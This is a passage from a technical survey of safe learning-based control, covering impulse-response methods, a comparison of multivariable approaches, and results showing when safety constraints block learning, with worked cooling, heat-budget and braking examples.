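Liu and Khosravi assume a stable system and describe it by its impulse response, the sequence of outputs that follows a single action of size 1. In the one-variable example, this sequence is 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. They keep a finite number of these coefficients in a vector μ and write the output as μ · φ(t), where φ(t) lists the current and recent actions. Keeping 20 coefficients in the example leaves out about 1% of the total effect of a constant action.

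This description requires more parameters, but it removes the powers of A that made the worst-case test so difficult. If the plausible coefficients form an ellipsoid with centre μ̂ and shape Σ, scaled by β, the worst output is exactly

|μ̂ · φ| + √(β φᵀΣφ)

The one-step formula therefore works at every step of a plan. This simplification partly relies on assuming that noise affects only the measurements, so it does not cover disturbances that move the system itself, which the earlier models included.

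The learner updates its Gaussian prior over the coefficients with each measurement. If the prior is correct, the posterior remains valid even when actions depend on past data. This avoids the large-sample bound's problem with adaptively chosen actions, but it requires choosing a prior.

The learner replaces its parameter set only when a new ellipsoid with the required probability fits inside the old one. As in the earlier correction for repeated updates, the failure probabilities add up to at most a total risk δ. If δ is 5%, the learner could allow 2.5% for the first set, 1.25% for the next, and so on. With two coefficients, the quantile used after ten updates gives a radius only 1.7 times as large as the quantile for a 2.5% risk would give with the same data.

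As in other forms of model-predictive control, the learner makes a new plan at every step, applies only its first action and requires the plan to end in a terminal set. From this set, a fixed rule keeps the actions and outputs within their limits forever, under every plausible model.

Terminal sets usually require considerable knowledge of the system, but here they do not, because φ lists past actions, which the learner knows exactly. The simplest rule is to do nothing. After enough steps, φ contains only zeros and the output is zero.

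The terminal set makes the planning problem recursively feasible, meaning that if a safe plan exists at one step, one also exists at the next. To form the next plan, the learner can drop the action it has just taken, keep the rest and add one action from the fixed rule. This plan remains safe because the set of plausible models never grows and the terminal set never shrinks.

The objective combines tracking error with a reward for informative actions. But the reward depends only on the size of the actions, so the actions may leave some directions unexplored. Liu and Khosravi therefore add a small bounded random term, as Dean and colleagues do, and tighten the constraints to allow for it. They prove that the uncertainty then shrinks to zero, although this could be very slow if the random term is very small.

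Their first simulation tests computing time, which a convex approximation reduced from 26.64 to 0.26 seconds on average. The simulation provides little evidence about safety, because the permitted actions could not take the true output above 1.7 and the limit was 4.

A more demanding simulation uses a randomly generated system with a longer impulse response. The prior gives each coefficient a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 8. The output must stay between −200 and 200, and the actions between −5 and 5. With 20 coefficients, for instance, the 95% prior set would permit a constant action of only about 0.9. The target output is a wave with peaks of 240, so following it exactly would break the output limit.

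In the run that Liu and Khosravi show, the output followed the wave poorly at first, then more closely as the parameter set shrank. The output stayed within the limit even when the wave exceeded it. The set shrank noticeably once there were more observations than coefficients. Minimising the expected tracking error led to faster learning than minimising the worst case. Liu and Khosravi repeated the simulation 200 times but do not report how many runs broke the limit.

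### What each method must know

The four methods that handle several variables differ most in what the operators must provide.

| Method | Needed at the start | Noise | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Estimates of A and B with small enough error bounds | Bounded disturbances | No violation at any time, if the error bounds hold |
| Li and colleagues | A bounded set of models and one controller that stabilises them all | Bounded disturbances | No violation during the run, with high probability |
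| Hutchinson and colleagues | A safe action or controller with some slack, and the constants κ, ρ and S | Gaussian disturbances | Each constraint holds with probability 1 − p at every step |
| Liu and Khosravi | A stable system and a correct prior over its impulse response | Gaussian measurement noise | All outputs stay within limits with probability 1 − δ |

The method of Hutchinson and colleagues requires information closest to what operators of a server floor are likely to know. Operators could use the starting radius to collect the first data, then switch to the convex program of Dean and colleagues once the error radius is small enough for the program to have a solution. This would require treating the disturbances as bounded, and both methods require measurements of the complete state. Liu and Khosravi's method requires only the actions and measured outputs, which suits real sensors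 better, but its guarantee does not cover the changes in server load and water temperature that disturb a real cooling system.

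## When the constraints prevent learning

The methods so far rely on safe actions that teach the learner something. This can fail in three ways. The nominal action may have no slack, so the learner knows of no other safe action. The safe actions may never reveal a parameter that the learner needs. Or each experiment may use up part of a safety margin that does not recover.

### No slack around the nominal action

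*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies repeated decisions in which the learner must satisfy an unknown constraint every round and sees only a noisy measurement of the constrained quantity. In one example, an action a is safe if f · a ≤ 0, where f is an unknown vector of length at most 1. At the start, the learner can be sure only that a = 0 is safe, because any other action would be unsafe for some possible f. But when a = 0, f · a is 0 whatever f is, so the measurements give no information about f and the learner can never establish that another action is safe to try.

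A learner can start exploring safely with only a little slack. If the constraint is f · a ≤ b with b > 0, every action of length up to b is safe. For linear losses, Sridharan and Yoo prove that regret then grows at most like (k/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of action coordinates, so halving the slack b doubles the bound.

The same thing can happen in a linear system. Suppose the limit in the one-variable example were x ≤ 0 instead of x ≤ 1, so that u* = 0 holds the average exactly at the limit. If the learner did not know whether u raises or lowers x, it could not safely change u. Operators usually do know the direction, since extra cooling lowers the temperature. The learner can then vary the action only towards more cooling, and because the system is linear, the data also determine the effect of less cooling. Operators can also choose a u* with more slack, although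 this usually makes exploration more expensive.

In the cooling simulation, the search certified no ball at model errors above 2.15%, but the nominal action had slack, so a small enough starting ball would still have produced useful data.

### Safe actions that reveal too little

Slack does not help if playing the safe actions reveals nothing about the others. Sridharan and Yoo describe a set of safe actions that the learner cannot expand even if it knows the constrained quantity exactly for every action in the set, because each action outside the set is still unsafe under some plausible model. If the best safe action lies outside the set and is better than every action inside by at least c, the learner's regret is at least cT over T rounds.

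If a valve has three settings with unrelated effects, knowing exactly what two of them do reveals nothing about the third. Linearity rules this out when the learner can make small changes in every direction. But if the learner can safely vary the fans but not the water valve, it never finds out what the valve does. For noise-free systems, the linear programs of Ahmadi and colleagues can prove that safe actions won't reveal the full dynamics.

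A weaker safety requirement removes both problems. If only the total violation over all rounds must stay small relative to T, the learner may use any action that is safe under at least one plausible model. When such an action turns out to be unsafe, the measurement helps rule out the model that permitted it. Sridharan and Yoo show that, for linear constraints, the total violation then grows roughly as √T. Such violations may be acceptable for a monthly energy limit, but not for a temperature limit that prevents damage to servers.

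### Where enlargement stops

Yang and colleagues describe the point at which no further expansion is possible as an equilibrium between a feasible zone and an uncertain model. The uncertain model lists, for every pair of state and action, all the next states that are still possible. A feasible zone is a set of such pairs from which the system can stay within its limits forever, whichever of the listed next states occur. Their procedure repeats two steps:

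1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore the whole zone, so that each pair in it has only one possible next state. Then delete possibilities outside the zone that are inconsistent with these observations.

The deletions rely on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the next state can change per unit change in the state and action. The model never becomes less precise, and the zone never shrinks. The process reaches equilibrium when neither step changes anything. The final zone may still be smaller than the one a controller could use if it knew the true dynamics.

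The analysis assumes a deterministic system, an initial model that includes the true dynamics, a valid upper bound on L and a non-empty initial zone. The learner must also be able to start from any state it chooses, but it cannot interrupt a run to avoid a violation.

In experiments on a double integrator with whole-number states and actions, the result depended sharply on L. With the true value of 1.73, the learner reached the entire true feasible zone after eight iterations. With L = 1.90 it needed ten, but with L = 2.00 it stopped at about 1% of the zone. On a pendulum with the default settings, it reached 52% of the zone. The exact deletion step is computationally intractable, so Yang and colleagues use an approximation, which may explain part of the shortfall on the pendulum.

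The early stops on the double integrator come from weak prior knowledge, not from the safety limits. In one run, the learner knew the exact dynamics for states within distance 1 of zero and actions between −1 and 1, yet it reached only 0.44% of the true zone. If it had also known that the system was linear, it could have calculated A and B from this region without any experiments.

### A margin that experiments use up

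Exploring the whole feasible zone takes many trials, and the equilibrium analysis assumes that one trial does not limit the next. This may be false for equipment that heats up or wears out. Saligrama asks whether a controller can collect enough evidence before it uses up its safety margin.

A commitment is the first action that leaves no safe way to continue under a model that is still plausible. The action may be safe on the true system, but the controller needs strong evidence against that model before acting, because the resulting measurement arrives too late to justify the action.

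Saligrama's main example is a device with a limited heat budget. In each round, the controller chooses a command u, here between 0 and 1, and earns a reward of u. The command uses θu² of the heat budget d, which never recovers and must not fall below zero. Suppose d starts at 1, and θ is 0 for a healthy device and 0.5 for a worn one. The controller observes only θu plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, not the remaining budget.

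On a worn device, the sum of the squared commands can be at most d/θ = 2, and the controller commits when it exceeds this limit. Over 1,000 rounds on a healthy device, a controller can earn up to 1,000. If it never commits, it can earn at most √(1,000 × 2), or about 45, by giving a command of about 0.045 every round. The ability to commit therefore raises the maximum by about 955.

The lower bound on regret follows from comparing the two devices. The controller applies the same rule to both and can tell them apart only by its measurements. If the measurements before commitment look similar, it must commit about equally often on both. Committing on a worn device breaks the limit, so the safety requirement allows it only very rarely. The controller must therefore often fail to commit on a healthy device too, losing most of the reward each time.

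To make "similar" precise, Saligrama uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the measurements are under the true model than under the other one. Its unit is the nat, and 1 nat corresponds to a typical likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Let I be the largest amount of information that any safe controller can collect before commitment, G the gain available only through commitment, and η the permitted risk of a violation. Then

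regret ≥ G (½ e^(−I) − η) − (largest possible reward) × η

The baseline is the best safe controller that is given the device's identity. The last term accounts for the rare runs that break the limit.

A command u provides (θu)²/(2σ²) nats, or 0.5u² with these numbers, where σ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise. The squared commands can add up to at most 2 before commitment, so the controller can safely gather at most 1 nat. Splitting the budget into many small commands does not help, because information and heat are both proportional to u², and waiting with u = 0 provides no information.

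Suppose T = 1,000 and the permitted risk is T⁻², or one in a million. Ignoring the negligible last term, the lower bound stays positive until I reaches 2 log 1,000 − log 2, about 13.1 nats. The controller has only 1 nat, so it loses at least ½e⁻¹ of the possible gain, which is about 18%, or 176 out of 955. A longer horizon does not reduce this share, because the available information stays at 1 nat while the amount required grows like 2 log T.

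The 18% figure comes from a simplified inequality, and the actual loss is much larger. Saligrama's exact inequality gives a loss of at least 90% for the same numbers. In this example, one can also calculate the best possible test directly. Once the controller has used the whole worn-device budget, its combined measurements differ between the two devices by only 1.4 standard deviations. A test that clears a worn device only once in a million runs then clears a healthy one in about 0.04% of runs, so nearly all of the gain is lost. If the operators accepted a 5% risk of clearing a worn device, the best test would clear 41% of healthy devices.

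A better sensor could also help, since reducing the noise from 0.5 to below 0.14 would bring the available information above 13.1 nats. Without noise, a single tiny command would reveal θ exactly.

Regret can grow sublinearly despite the lost share. If the better device also wears, with θ = 0.125, it can earn about 89 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 45 for the other device. The controller still loses at least 28% of the difference, but both rewards grow only like √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero.

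### A linear system with linear regret

Saligrama proves the same kind of result for a linear system with a quadratic cost. A constant load w pushes up a variable x, and the controller can push it down with an action p:

x(t+1) = ρ x(t) + w − p(t)

The controller also has a second action, q, which does not affect x. One of the two actions draws on a hidden reserve that never refills, but the controller does not know which. A noisy sensor shows only how much the current actions take from the reserve. The penalty at each step is x² plus λ times the sum of the squares of the two actions.

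Take ρ = 0.8, w = 0.2 and λ = 1. With no action, x stays at 1 and the cost is 1 per step. Holding p = 0.2 brings x to zero and reduces the cost to 0.04 per step. If q is the action that draws on the reserve, the controller can hold p at 0.2 forever. If p draws on it and the reserve starts at 1, the reserve is empty after five steps.

With actions between 0 and 1 and sensor noise of standard deviation 1, the controller can gather at most about 1 nat of information before it commits. If p is harmless, its long-run regret is then at least 0.18 per step. Measuring x perfectly does not help, because x moves the same way in both cases. The result also holds when actions can be negative and the reserve falls by the square of the action, so that reversing an action does not restore the reserve it used.

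Even a very weak effect can prevent adaptation. Suppose q certainly draws on the reserve and p may also draw on it, by p/√T at each step. The effect of p is almost impossible to detect, but if it exists, a constant p removes an amount proportional to √T over T steps, which exceeds any fixed reserve for large enough T. Saligrama shows that the controller then loses almost all of the long-run gain.

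The example violates two assumptions of the 2017 method. Lu and colleagues assume that the learner observes every state variable and that the influence of past actions dies out, but the reserve is a hidden state that never recovers.

For some systems without process noise, operators can calculate an upper bound on the available information before they start. Suppose the planned actions, stacked into one vector u, provide information uᵀMu/(2σ²), and safety before commitment requires uᵀQ_j u ≤ b_j for each constraint j. If non-negative multipliers λ_j make Σ λ_j Q_j − M positive semidefinite, the information is at most Σ λ_j b_j/(2σ²). In the heat-budget example, M is 0.25 times the identity, Q is the identity and b is 2, so λ = 0.25 gives a bound of exactly 1 nat. A semidefinite program can find the multipliers that give the tightest bound. A small bound that holds for every horizon shows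 that the controller cannot gather enough evidence, but a large bound does not show that it can.

Limited information can still help when there are more than two possibilities. Saligrama simulates eight components, one of which drifts towards its limit. The controller can inspect one component per round and has 36 rounds before it must act. It then divides its protection among the components it has not ruled out, and output is lower when more of them remain. On average 3.6 of the eight remained, which recovered 28% of the gap in output between ruling out none and knowing which one drifts. The controller never ruled out the drifting component in 100,000 runs.

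### When safe experiments are enough

Saligrama also gives conditions under which learning succeeds. The unknown parameter must stay fixed. Each experiment must be safe and informative, and must end with the system back in a common state, by a reset if necessary. The reward lost through caution must also shrink as the estimate improves. The proof covers only the case where there is a single unknown parameter and the operators know which direction is cautious.

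A braking test meets these conditions. A vehicle starts at distance 1 from a wall with an unknown braking strength θ between 0.5 and 1.5. Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2θ), so the highest safe speed is √(2θ). Each stop gives a noisy measurement of θ, and the vehicle then returns to the start. If the controller chooses each new speed using the lower end of a confidence interval for θ, its regret grows at most like √(T log T). If the true θ is 1, a controller that always assumed the worst case of 0.5 would drive at speed 1 every time instead of 1.41.

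The controller needs the confidence interval to avoid hitting the wall. If it used the average measurement directly, it would overestimate θ half the time and hit the wall whenever it did. More data would make the overestimates smaller but no less likely. By the eleventh run, there would be an 82% chance that it had hit the wall at least once. The cautious controller, which uses the interval, never hit the wall in 20,000 simulated sequences of 5,000 runs each.

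### What the positive results assume

Hutchinson and colleagues avoid exhausting the margin in their √T result by assuming that the system is stable under the zero action and keeps a fixed slack at every step. The effect of each exploratory action fades, so the learner can keep applying small random actions, and information grows in proportion to time. The 2017 method benefits from stability in the same way. A server room fits this assumption well.

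A budget that recovers slowly may still allow the controller to learn enough. In a version of the heat-budget example, Saligrama uses θ = 1 for the worn device, noise of 1 and a budget of 2 that regains b per round. The controller can gather 1 + bT/2 nats in T rounds. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds and b = 0.1, it would have the required 13.8 nats after about 256 rounds. With b = 0.01, it would still have too few at the end of the horizon.

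Process noise is only a partial safeguard against constraints that prevent learning. Li and colleagues can learn from one trajectory without restarts partly because disturbances keep moving the state, and Hutchinson and colleagues likewise assume noise in every state direction. But noise mainly helps identify the state matrix A. In Saligrama's examples, noise elsewhere in the system does not reveal the unknown effect of the actions on a hidden margin.

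Measuring the margin itself helps. In the original heat-budget example, suppose the controller uses half of the worn-device budget and then stops, leaving a margin of 0.5 on a worn device and 1 on a healthy one. A sensor that reads the margin with noise of 0.5 provides half a nat per reading, so 28 readings provide 14 nats without further risk. The errors must be independent between readings, since a constant offset could look like wear. The positive results for constrained control also assume that the learner observes every state variable, as Schiffer and Janson do when they show that a binding constraint can speed up learning.

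Resets restore the margin directly. They are realistic for a vehicle on a test track or a robot in a laboratory, and Ahmadi and colleagues assume them throughout. On a server floor, applying u* until the temperatures settle does not undo wear on the fans and valves. A few hours of exploration probably use up very little of a fan's life, but the wear may be more significant for a battery that ages with every deep discharge or a structure that accumulates metal fatigue.
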